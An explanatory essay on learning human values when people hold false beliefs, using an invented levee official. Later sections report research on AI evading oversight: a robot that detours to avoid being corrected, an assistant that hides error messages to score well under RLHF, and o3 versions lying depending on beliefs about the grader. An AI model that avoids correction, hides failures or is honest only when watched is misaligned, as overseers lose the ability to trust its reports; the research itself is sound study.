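Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, writes that observed choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that researchers commonly deal with this by assuming that people hold particular expectations. An economist who assumes that the invented official knows the true odds will conclude that she values the river at more than $4.4m, even if she has never looked at the river. Manski recommends measuring people's subjective probabilities and using them to check or relax such assumptions.

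Choices can mislead for reasons other than false beliefs. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) quotes a review in which the economists Bernheim and Taubinsky note that many different models of how people choose can account for the same choices. In their experience, getting professionals to agree on the right model is extremely hard, even when everyone knows what people choose.

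### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. They then suppose that a system already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it can't learn anything more by watching.

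Even then, every possible reward function fits the behaviour, because one can always define a planner that ignores the reward function and produces exactly that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the system does next, it can't rule out a reward function under which its losses are at least half as large as the worst possible.

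An obvious reply is that most of these explanations are needlessly complicated, and that the system should prefer simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to generate the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum, because each adds very little to the program for the behaviour. For the invented official, they would be:

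- She wants nothing at all, and refuses levees as a reflex.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, whatever that is, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always picks the worst action by her own standards.

A fourth rival is harder to dismiss as a trick. It starts with a sensible explanation of the official and reverses both her goals and her planner. Instead of wanting a dry town and pursuing it fairly well, she wants a flooded town and pursues it so badly that she takes exactly the same actions. This adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so a preference for simplicity can't be used to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

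Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person has to include the size of each such bias. It also has to settle what counts as irrational, but people disagree about that across and within cultures, and sometimes contradict their own earlier answers.

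The result depends somewhat on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict it to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Nobody has settled on a definition of "reasonable", but the restriction excludes only rather contrived languages. They also find that the problem remains if they count a program's running time as well as its length.

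### What a normative assumption adds

People judge every day what others want and when they are mistaken, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" are about which goals are more likely than others, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

Most of these assumptions are so familiar that nobody thinks to write them down. One example in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes when the two conflict. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand, so developers would have to try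 some assumptions, see what the system infers, and revise them.

A poker hand in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows how much conclusions about a person's preferences depend on these assumptions. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the unlikely pair. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, but each leads her to call when combined with the matching belief about Bob's cards.

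In practice, one could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that interpreting her behaviour this way already requires many normative assumptions. One would be that Alice wants the same thing from Bob in both hands.

We can therefore still diagnose a mistake under the theorem, but every diagnosis depends partly on an assumption that somebody chose. An engineer in the invented town might assume that officials prefer dry streets to wet ones and act fairly sensibly on their beliefs. This rules out an official who secretly wants a flood. It leaves open whether the real official misjudges the odds or loves the view, but evidence can help settle that.

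### Inferring preferences, false beliefs and temptation together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, make their assumptions explicit in an algorithm. It considers many possible people, simulates each of them, and checks which would have behaved like the person observed:

1. Describe a possible person by what each outcome is worth to them, what they believe at the start, how strongly they prefer immediate rewards, whether they foresee the effect of that preference on their later choices, and how random their choices are.
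2. Simulate the person's decisions. They work out the expected value of each action from their current beliefs, and pick an action with probability proportional to e^(α × expected value). If α is 0 the choice is random, and if α is very large they almost always pick the action they think is best. They update their beliefs whenever they see something new.
3. Calculate how probable the observed actions would be for this simulated person.
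4. Repeat this for a grid of possible people, and weight each one by the probability from step 3 multiplied by their probability beforehand. Evans and colleagues begin with every value in a fixed range equally likely.
5. Add up the weights to find the probability of each preference, belief or bias.

The model includes a preference for immediate rewards because people make plans and then abandon them. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets the strength of the preference. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person takes $100 today instead. A month earlier, $110 on day 31 is worth $3.44 and $100 on day 30 is worth $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the $110. On day 30 they change their mind. Evans and colleagues call a person naive if they don't expect this change, and sophisticated if they do.

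The test cases are people walking to lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she has full knowledge of the restaurants, the algorithm infers either that her choices are very random or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, so she may be sophisticated and avoiding temptation.

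Beth's route could also reflect a false belief. Suppose a noodle shop on her route is closed. If she was confident it was open, a strong liking for noodles best explains her route, but if she knew it was closed, the route is no evidence about noodles either way. The algorithm tracks this connection, so learning what Beth believed would also change its estimate of what she likes. A system that assumed she was fully informed would leave out the possibility that she wanted noodles.

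Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm with human judgement in three experiments. In the first, 120 people were told that the walker had accurate information, and saw the routes after two earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, people knew nothing about the walker's preferences or knowledge and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for a route like Alice's and 40 for one like Beth's. For each route, the three most common types of explanation were the same for the algorithm and the participants, and both favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation.

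In the third experiment, 50 people watched a walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. If each participant gave a single yes-or-no answer, the usual 95% margin would be nearer 14 points. The result still counts against assuming that people most value what they choose most often, which would favour doughnuts.

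A deeper limitation of the experiments is that they measure agreement with human observers. The walkers were drawings on a grid and had no real preferences to infer. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard. Their algorithm can also find only the errors that its designers included. If the invented official misunderstands what a levee does, and the algorithm doesn't include that possibility, it will have to attribute her refusal to the odds, her tastes or chance.

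Accurate predictions don't show that a system has solved the problem either. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports a test in which a model predicted which of 24 places a simulated agent was heading for. Accuracy barely changed when the part of the model that represented beliefs was removed, but fell sharply when the part for desires was removed. But the agents believed that at most five of the places were closed, so beliefs rarely mattered to the prediction. A system could score well on such a test and still fail in the few cases where a teacher is mistaken, so designers should test those cases separately.

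### When the teacher is still learning

The methods above treat the teacher's way of choosing as fixed, but many teachers choose better with experience, like a film viewer who tries several genres before finding that she likes thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a system can infer from watching such a person. The person sees how rewarding each action was, but the system sees only the actions. What the system can infer depends on how the person learns.

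The first model treats the person as a no-regret learner. Regret is the total reward the person would have got by always choosing the best action, minus the total they actually got. The person may make many bad choices early on, but their average regret per choice must shrink towards zero. A system can find the best action for such a person by predicting that it is whatever they did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the person's total regret after T choices is at most f(T), then the system's total loss from following its own predictions is at most 1 + f(T). The extra 1 covers the system's first guess. When there are several situations, the system remembers the last action in each, and the extra term becomes the number of situations.

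In general, the system cannot learn how much the person values the other actions. Someone who always picks the first of several options may care only about that option, or may like all of them equally. They have no regret in either case, and the system cannot learn which is true however long it watches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the system's total error therefore grows in proportion to the number of choices.

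The second model is a Boltzmann-rational learner, who picks better options more often but sometimes picks worse ones. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × its estimated reward), where β is the person's consistency, and the estimates approach the true rewards over time. The worse choices are useful to the system because their frequencies show how the options compare. Suppose an official picks one flood measure each spring, and in the long run picks dredging 60% of the time, sandbags 30% and new pumps 10%. If β is 1, dredging is worth ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 more to her than sandbags, and sandbags are worth ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 more than pumps.

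Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the person's total error grows like the square root of the number of choices, the total error of a system using this counting method grows only slightly faster, so its average error per choice approaches zero. The guarantee applies once the person has tried every action, and it is weak when they pick some action very rarely. The method also requires knowing β. Similar guarantees for two other measures, matching the person's best action and matching their whole pattern of choices, remain conjectures.

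These theorems offer little help with the levee. Both kinds of learner eventually discover what is good for them because they act many times and see the results. The official decides about a levee once, and there is a 74% chance that no flood will occur in the next 30 years. Because floods are so rare, she could easily hold a false belief about them for the rest of her life.

### Comparing futures instead of watching actions

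A system can also show a teacher two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. Developers who use RLHF to train robots and game-playing systems often do this. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) show in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that such comparisons can separate goals from beliefs if the system scores the clips correctly.

In one example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and every step carries a small penalty. One clip shows a single step that leaves the robot at the left edge of a grid. The other shows two steps that leave it in a better position. The standard method adds up the rewards within each clip, which gives −1 for the first and −2 for the second. But a sensible person may prefer the second because they also consider what happens next. Someone who wrongly believes that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, will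 prefer the first.

An alternative method scores each step by how much worse it is than the best step available. This takes the future into account but assumes that the person predicts it correctly. If the person believes that the grid wraps around and the system correctly models it as having edges, the system will wrongly infer that there is something valuable at the left edge.

Marklund and Van Roy's method, the bootstrapped return, gives a clip two parts:

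score = rewards during the clip + V(final position),

where V is the person's own estimate, right or wrong, of the rewards still to come. Suppose reaching the treasure is worth 10 and each step costs 1. A person with the false belief might give the left edge a V of 9, so the first clip scores −1 + 9 = 8. Someone who knows the grid might give it a V of 5, so the same clip scores 4. (These figures are only for illustration.) The difference between the two people is entirely in V, and the rewards the system should pursue are the same.

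Their Alignment Theorem shows that this works under certain assumptions. The person's real preferences between complete futures must come from adding up some reward function, and they must prefer a clip whenever they prefer the futures they imagine following it. Any combination of rewards and V that reproduces all their choices between clips will then contain rewards that match their real preferences. This holds even if the imagined futures are quite wrong. But the person must also believe that where a clip ends has only a temporary effect on the future, which excludes someone who thinks that one wrong move could ruin everything forever.

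This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the theorem's assumptions about how goals and beliefs combine to produce a choice are themselves normative. Clips also provide better evidence than actions alone, since a clip shows the person whether they are getting what they want.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method only in simulation. Their two simulated people both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid, but one thought it could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same goal from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons, or 600 per square, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is far more than most teachers would tolerate. Learning was slower when the person's expectations about the future had more influence on the score, and faster when both clips ended in the same place, because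 V is then the same for both and cancels out. The method also assumes that the person sees everything that happens in a clip.

The cancellation suggests a question for the invented official. The system can show her two possible versions of the next 30 years, both without a flood. In the first, a levee blocks the view throughout. In the second, the river stays open until the last day, when the town builds the same levee, but the town is poorer by some amount. Both end with the same levee in place, so her beliefs about floods shouldn't affect her choice. If she would accept a cost of up to $5m for the open river, her taste is enough to explain why she refused a levee worth $4.4m net. If she would accept only $1m, her taste can't explain the refusal, and the system should look for a mistake.

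### Evidence that breaks the tie

Suppose the system considers only two explanations of the invented official's refusal, "misreads the odds" and "prizes the river view", and gives each a probability of 50%. Both predict that she will refuse. After she refuses, the probability that she misreads the odds is

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

The refusals so far don't help the system distinguish between the two explanations, and ten more wouldn't either. The system needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than under the other.

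| Evidence | If she misreads the odds | If she prizes the view |
|---|---|---|
| Her estimate of the chance of a flood | Far too low | Roughly right |
| Her reason for refusing | The levee is unnecessary | The levee would wall off the river |
| Her choice after learning the true odds | Probably changes | Probably stays the same |
| Her reaction if a flood comes | Surprise, and regret about the levee | Distress, but less surprise |

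Asking for her beliefs is Manski's remedy. The system asks how likely a flood is, and she replies that a flood is almost impossible. Suppose that someone who misreads the odds would give this answer with probability 0.9, and someone who prizes the view would give it with probability 0.1. The probability that she misreads the odds becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 90%.

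The system learns more from this one answer than it could from any number of refusals. But the result depends heavily on the 0.1, the assumed chance that an official who loves the river would say that a flood is almost impossible. Such officials may play down the danger to win the argument. If half of them would, the figure falls to 0.45/0.70, or 64%. The result also depends on the starting probability. If she has campaigned for years to keep the river open, the system might begin with only a 20% chance that she misreads the odds, and her answer would raise it to 69% with the original 0.1. Similarly, de Font-Reaulx notes that knowing Ben hates anchovies is evidence that he picked up the wrong can.

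Asking for her reasons shows how her wants depend on each other. De Font-Reaulx describes Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu and believes the vaccine will help, not because she values being vaccinated for itself. A system that misses this has confused a means with an end. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the value it adds by changing the chances of other things the person cares about. For the levee, before its price, the first part is −w and the second is 40q. An official who says "I'd hate to lose the river" is talking about the first part, and one who says "we don't need it" is talking about the second. People do invent reasons after the fact, which weakens this evidence.

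Changing what the teacher knows is closer to a direct test. With Alice, that would mean letting her see Bob's cards. Suppose the system is 90% confident that the official misread the odds, and tells her that the chance of a flood over 30 years is 26%. Someone who misread the odds might now accept the levee with probability 0.8, and someone who prizes the view with probability 0.1. If she accepts it, the probability that she had misread the odds rises to 0.72/0.73, or 99%. If she still refuses, it falls to 0.18/0.27, or 67%. It doesn't fall further because she may not have believed the figure.

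Surprise and regret come after the decision, often too late to help with it. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets smoking. This regret doesn't point to a false belief, and neither does that of the teacher who eats candy in front of the television. Surprise is more specific evidence of a false belief, because it shows that the person expected something else. The system might not have to wait for the invented town to flood. If a similar town on the same river floods and the official is astonished, she probably had the odds wrong.

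So far we have assumed that only one of the two explanations is true, but both could be. An official might believe that a flood is almost impossible and also value the open river at $5m. She would give the same answer about floods as someone who had only misread the odds. But she would still refuse the levee after learning the true odds, so her preference isn't misinformed. A system that built the levee because she was 90% likely to have misread the odds would overrule her taste, so it should also ask what the river is worth to her.

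## Supplying facts the teacher lacks

If a system suspects that its teacher lacks a fact, it can tell the teacher the fact and ask again, or it can keep the goals it has inferred and work out which choice would best serve them under more accurate beliefs. In the invented town, suppose the official refuses the $6m levee because she thinks a flood would do $15m of damage, when the true figure is $40m. The system could show her the damage estimates and ask whether she still refuses, or it could replace her $15m with $40m in its own calculation and find that the levee is worth $4.4m net.

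### Telling the teacher and asking again

1. Compare what the teacher seems to believe with what the system has good evidence for, and list the differences.
2. Drop any difference that couldn't change her choice.
3. Tell her the rest, and say where each fact comes from.
4. Check that she has taken it in, for example by asking how much damage she now expects.
5. Ask for her choice again, and give the new answer more weight than the old one as evidence of her goals.

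If an official still prefers the open river after hearing the true figure, the system needs step 4 to determine whether the official believed it.

The main advantage of telling the teacher the missing facts is that she weighs them herself, so the system doesn't need an accurate model of her values. She can also correct the system's facts. An official given an estimate of $40m may reply that it includes a factory that closed last year. But telling her takes up her time, and it doesn't work when she is out of reach or the decision has to be made in seconds. The choice of facts and wording can also push her towards an answer.

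### Recomputing the choice

The system can follow the main steps of Yudkowsky's correction for the man who mistakes bleach for water. It keeps the values it has inferred, replaces the false beliefs and recalculates the choice. Before recalculating, it has to separate what the teacher values for its own sake from what she values as a means, because only the first group should stay fixed. It then proposes the best option, or acts on it if the teacher has given it that authority.

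To separate ends from means, a system needs more than a list of what the teacher likes. De Font-Reaulx points out that an ordinary utility function records how much a person values an outcome but not whether they value it for the sake of another. If a system has recorded "dislikes levees" as one of the official's basic goals, nothing it learns about floods will change its answer.

His vaccination example shows how the calculation works when the system does know the reason. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 100 to Miriam, and she thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4% (made-up figures). The vaccination is then worth 100 × 0.06 = 6 to her. If a test shows she is already immune, her risk is zero with or without the vaccine, and the vaccination is worth nothing. The system can work this out even if Miriam has never faced a choice about immunity. Similarly, de Font-Reaulx is confident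 that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom.

Recomputing is fast, and it can reinterpret thousands of old ratings that rested on the same false belief. But it relies on the inferred goals, which may be wrong. Suppose the system estimates that the open river is worth $2m to the official. With the correct odds and damage, the levee is worth 10.4 − 2 − 6 = $2.4m to her, so the system recommends it. If the river is actually worth $5m to her, the levee is worth −$0.6m and the recommendation is wrong. The system could look up the damage figure in a report, but not what the river is worth to her.

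When the teacher is available and the decision is important, the system can use both repairs. It recomputes the choice to find which facts matter, tells her those facts, and uses its result to predict her answer. If her answer differs, the system has probably misjudged her goals, or she knows something it doesn't.

### Which facts are worth having

A flood plan depends on thousands of facts, and the official can't read them all. The system needs to identify the ones that could change her choice. The usual measure of a fact's usefulness is its value of information, which is how much better her decision would be, on average, if she knew the fact before deciding.

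So far the levee has stood on sound ground. On unsound ground, water would seep underneath and the levee would prevent only half the expected loss, or $5.2m, so it would be worth 5.2 − 6 = −$0.8m. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the ground is unsound. If the town builds at once, the expected value is

0.8 × $4.4m + 0.2 × (−$0.8m) = $3.36m.

If it surveys first, it builds only on sound ground and otherwise does nothing:

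0.8 × $4.4m + 0.2 × $0 = $3.52m.

The difference is $0.16m, so the town should pay up to that much for a survey that is always right. Multiplying the 0.2 chance of bad news by the $0.8m loss that the news would prevent gives the same figure more directly.

The same calculation ranks other unknown facts, if the town takes each one alone and assumes that everything else is as expected.

| What might be true | Chance | Levee's worth if so | Value of finding out |
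|---|---|---|---|
| The state is about to dig a bypass channel, which would prevent floods without a levee | 5% | −$6m | $0.30m |
| The ground is unsound | 20% | −$0.8m | $0.16m |
| The levee will cost $7m, not $6m | 50% | $3.4m | $0 |

The bypass channel is the least likely of the three but the most valuable to ask about, and a phone call might answer the question. The cost overrun is the most likely, but knowing about it wouldn't help with this decision because the town would build the levee anyway.

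This ranking applies to facts that nobody in the town knows yet. If the system already knows a fact, it should value telling the official by how much her choice would improve. The official who puts the damage at $15m will order the levee once she hears the true figure, so telling her is worth $4.4m. Telling the one who puts it at $30m is worth nothing here, because she already wants the levee. The system should also test facts in groups, since two corrections together may change her choice when neither would alone.

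An unreliable source can be worth much less than a perfect one. Suppose a survey detects all unsound ground but also wrongly reports 5% of sound ground as unsound. Out of 100 such sites, it would report 24 as unsound, including 4 that are sound. Building on all 24 would lose 20 × $0.8m = $16m and gain 4 × $4.4m = $17.6m, so the town would do slightly better to build even after a bad result. The survey is therefore worth nothing, because its result could never change the decision.

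A system can also lack facts about what its teacher wants, and some designs give it a reason not to find out. Arbital describes a delivery robot that thinks there is a 60% chance the user wants an item at home and a 40% chance they want it at the office. A correct delivery is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, so the user could correct the robot.

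If the robot adopts the most probable goal, it will now score home as 1 and the office as 0. A route past the restaurant then has an expected score of 0.6, because there is a 40% chance that the user will send the robot to the office. A route that avoids the user scores 1, so the robot would accept a detour that lowered its score by up to 0.4 to avoid being corrected.

Arbital gives two solutions. The robot can learn preferences about how it should behave, since most users would object to a robot that avoided them. Or its designers can fix its goal as "whatever the user turns out to want, given everything the robot will observe". Passing the restaurant is then worth 1 and avoiding it is worth 0.6, so the robot will go out of its way to ask. The second solution is tidier, but hard to apply when the robot can't calculate the probabilities of all the things a person might want. A system that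 is supposed to tell its teacher a fact and ask again needs one of these solutions, because otherwise it might treat the new answer as a threat to its current goal.

### What happens when people are told

The largest body of evidence on giving people facts they lack comes from medicine. Patient decision aids are pamphlets, videos or web pages that describe a medical choice, give the benefits and harms of each option, and help patients work out what matters most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reviews 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. It is the latest edition of a review for Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence. The trials compared the aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

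Patients who used an aid scored 11.9 points higher out of 100 on knowledge of their options across 107 of the trials. They were also 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, and 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that matched their own informed values (95% interval 1.44 to 2.13). If 40% of patients under usual care made a matching choice, about 70% would with an aid.

Stacey and colleagues rate the evidence on knowledge and risk as high-certainty but the evidence on whether choices match patients' values as only moderate. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a summary for the public, explains that few of the trials measured matching. Only 21 of the 209 did, with 9,377 participants. Most trials also reported too little about blinding for the reviewers to judge it. The aids both give patients facts and help them clarify their values,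 so the trials can't show how much of the improvement came from the facts.

The aids made no clear difference to regret, but regret is a poor test of whether a choice was informed. They added only about a minute and a half to consultations when patients used them with their doctor, and no time when patients used them beforehand.

### Predicting what informed voters would want

Political scientists have used a form of recomputing on voters. In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, the political scientist Scott Althaus describes a tradition that identifies people's interests with their "fully informed" preferences. He quotes Jane Mansbridge's definition, under which these are the preferences people would have with perfect information, including what they would learn by living through the results of each choice. No survey can supply that much information, so researchers estimate something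 more modest:

1. Ask a sample of people for their opinion on a policy, test their political knowledge, and record traits such as age, income and education.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts opinion from knowledge and traits, and let the effect of knowledge differ between groups.
3. Set everybody's knowledge to the highest level, leave their other traits alone, and add up the predicted opinions.

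Suppose that half the residents of the invented town live by the river and half on the hill. A poll finds the following.

| | Know the odds of a flood | Support for the levee among those who know | Support among those who don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Hill | 60% | 40% | 30% |

Total support is 46%, so the levee loses the poll. To estimate how an informed vote would go, the model assigns each resident the opinion of informed people from the same part of town. This gives the average of 80% and 40%, or 60%, so the levee would win. Counting only the residents who know the odds would give 50%, because three-quarters of them live on the hill, which overrepresents that part of town.

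*Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus, 1998) applied this method to policy questions from US election surveys and found that opinion surveys often misrepresent the mix of voices in a society, because political knowledge is low on average and some groups have much more of it than others.

A common objection is that informed people differ from uninformed people in ways the model leaves out. Riverside residents who know the odds may have looked them up because they were already afraid of floods. In that case, telling their neighbours the odds wouldn't raise support to 80%, and the 60% estimate is too high. Adding more traits to the model helps only if researchers have measured the right ones.

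An experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing who gets the information. Martin Gilens's *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001) reports experiments that gave some survey respondents a specific fact, such as how small a share of the US federal budget goes to foreign aid. These facts changed people's views, especially among those who already knew a lot about politics. Gilens also found that tests of general political knowledge did not adequately capture the effect of specific facts. A model that raises everyone's general knowledge may therefore miss a specific fact that would have changed their minds.

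*Knowledge and Collective Preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) compared the statistical method with telling people the facts, using the same respondents. The telling took place in a deliberative poll, where people receive balanced briefings, question experts and discuss an issue before they answer again. Both methods indicated that political awareness strongly affects individual preferences on a range of major policies. Some of the individual changes cancel out when preferences are added up across a population. A value learner with a single teacher can't count on this, because nobody else's mistakes could offset hers.

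### When the teacher can't see what the system did

The missing facts may be about the system's own actions, in which case the teacher often depends on the system to reveal them. The operator with a friend in hiding depends on the system in this way. Soares uses the case to argue that what a person observes isn't enough to define what they prefer, since most people would reject the abandonment if they could see it.

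Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem for RLHF. In their model the human never sees the full sequence of events, s, but only an observation, o, such as a log file. The human gives each possible sequence a probability B(s | o) and scores the observation by the average value of what might have happened:

score(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s),

where G(s) is what the human would think of the sequence if they saw all of it. Standard RLHF assumes that the human did see all of it, so it trains the system to produce high scores, whatever lies behind them.

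In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed, and that a success is worth 6 to the user, a visible failure −2 and a hidden failure −5. When the log mentions nothing, the user thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0. The silent log therefore scores 0.2 × (−5) = −1. (These figures are invented.)

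| | Average score from the user | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2 | 2 |
| Hide errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5 |

RLHF would teach this assistant to hide its errors. But if the user put the chance of a hidden failure above 40%, a silent log would score worse than a visible error, so the assistant would no longer benefit from hiding them. Lang and colleagues calculated the equivalent threshold for their own figures, and simulated assistants switched behaviour at the predicted point.

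In this failure, called deceptive inflation, the system makes the human overestimate its results by more than the best policy would, and it gets a higher score than that policy. The opposite failure, overjustification, is giving up too much to avoid being underestimated. For example, suppose a PhD student meets an adviser for an hour a week and could explain the week's work in 15 minutes. If the student spends the whole hour explaining it, the adviser is better informed, but they have no time to discuss what to do next. An assistant makes the same mistake if, to prove it did the work, it fills the log with details the user doesn't want.

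Lang and colleagues prove that if one policy earns the best scores but isn't truly best, and another is truly best but scores lower, the first must commit at least one of these failures compared with the second. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

Lang and colleagues' repair is a form of recomputing. If the system has information about what the human believed on seeing each log, it can search for values that would explain the human's choices under those beliefs. In four toy cases with simulated humans, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the repaired version found it in three. This is only a proof of concept, because Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck and the system was given the simulated humans' exact beliefs.

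Even a perfect model of the user's beliefs can't recover values that never affected the feedback. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the user thinks the two cases are equally likely and scores the log at 6, that score is the average of their values. Both could be worth 6, or success without hiding could be worth 1 and success with hiding 11. A system that settled on the second explanation would keep hiding errors.

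The friend in hiding is an extreme case. If the operator fully trusts the reports, the system can correctly attribute the operator's approval to the belief that the friend is safe. But the operator never believes that the system has abandoned the friend, so the ratings contain no information about how bad that would be. The system has to learn this another way, such as by describing an abandonment and asking the operator about it.

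Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to make the repair more realistic. Nobody assigns probabilities to every possible sequence of events, so they represent a belief as a list of features and how strongly the human thinks each one is present. They cite an experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. On video, the hand sometimes seemed to hold the ball when it was only hovering in front of it, and the evaluators rewarded it. A system with a model of the evaluators' beliefs could attribute the reward to grasping instead of hovering.

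Feedback then determines the human's values if the observations produce beliefs varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. For example, if every video that suggests a grasp also suggests a lift, the system can learn only their combined value from the ratings. Lang and Forré also show that the system can use a richer set of features than the human's, provided that a linear translation converts its features into the human's and fits what the human believes about each observation. They suggest building such a set from a large AI model's internal representations, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

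*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) treats training as a game between an AI agent and a monitor that sees only part of what the agent does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that the willingness of versions of OpenAI's o3 model to lie depended much more on their beliefs about the grader late in training than early on. If a model is honest only when it expects to be checked, its teacher can't treat good behaviour under observation as evidence of how it behaves unobserved.

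### When the system's own facts are wrong

Both repairs assume the system knows better than the teacher. Suppose the system's estimate of a 1% yearly chance of a flood in the invented town comes from river records that end before a new dam opened upstream. The true chance is now 0.2% a year, or about 6% over 30 years. The expected loss is therefore $2.3m, so a $6m levee has a net value of −$3.7m. The official knows about the dam and refuses the levee.

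A system that recomputes her choice will replace her correct belief with its false one and recommend the levee, even if its model of her values is perfect. Telling her what it believes is safer because she can mention the dam. But if she trusts the system more than her own memory, she may accept the 1% figure and order the levee, and the system will treat her new answer as confirmation that it was right.

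The system can protect itself by treating her disagreement as evidence about the river as well as about her. Suppose it is 90% sure of its figure, and that she would dispute the figure with probability 0.2 if it were right and 0.8 if it were wrong. Her objection then lowers the probability that the figure is right to 0.18/0.26, or 69%. This raises the most that checking the records could be worth from 0.1 × $3.7m, or about $0.4m, to about $1.1m, so the system should check them before it tries to persuade her.

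The system can also be wrong about what the teacher believed. Suppose an evaluator saw that the robot hand was only near the ball and praised it for getting close. A system that assumes she was fooled will conclude that she was praising a grasp. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about the teacher's beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values, as long as knowing the beliefs exactly would be enough to determine those values. The guarantee doesn't cover large errors, such as assuming that the teacher is ignorant whenever she disagrees.

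## Correcting concepts the teacher misunderstands

The official in the invented town can accept every figure the system gives her and still mistakenly refuse the levee if she understands a word differently from the engineers. She may misunderstand a term, such as "hundred-year flood". She may simplify a situation so much that she leaves out something relevant. Or she may rely on a concept that matches nothing in the world, such as the river's "natural course" when engineers have moved the channel twice and nobody knows where it ran before.

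### A misread term

Engineers use "hundred-year flood" to mean a flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The official thinks it means one flood every hundred years. Because the last one was 20 years ago, she expects almost no flood losses during a 30-year plan and rejects a levee with a net benefit of $4.4m.

More facts won't change her mind. If the system raises her damage figure from $15m to $40m, she will still multiply it by zero. If the engineers confirm that this is a hundred-year flood, or find records that date the last one, she will become more confident that she is right.

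The system can detect the misreading by restating the fact in other words. If the teacher accepts "this is a hundred-year flood" but disputes "there is a 1% chance of such a flood next year", she doesn't see that the two statements mean the same thing. The system can also ask her for predictions that would differ between the correct reading and the misreading.

| Question | If she reads the term correctly | If she thinks floods come a century apart |
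|---|---|---|
| How many such floods should we expect in 1,000 years? | About 10 | About 10 |
| How likely is one next year? | 1% | Almost impossible |
| Could two come in the same century? | Yes, with a chance of about 1 in 4 | No |
| One town flooded last year and a similar town flooded 99 years ago. Which needs a levee more? | Both need it equally | The town that flooded 99 years ago |

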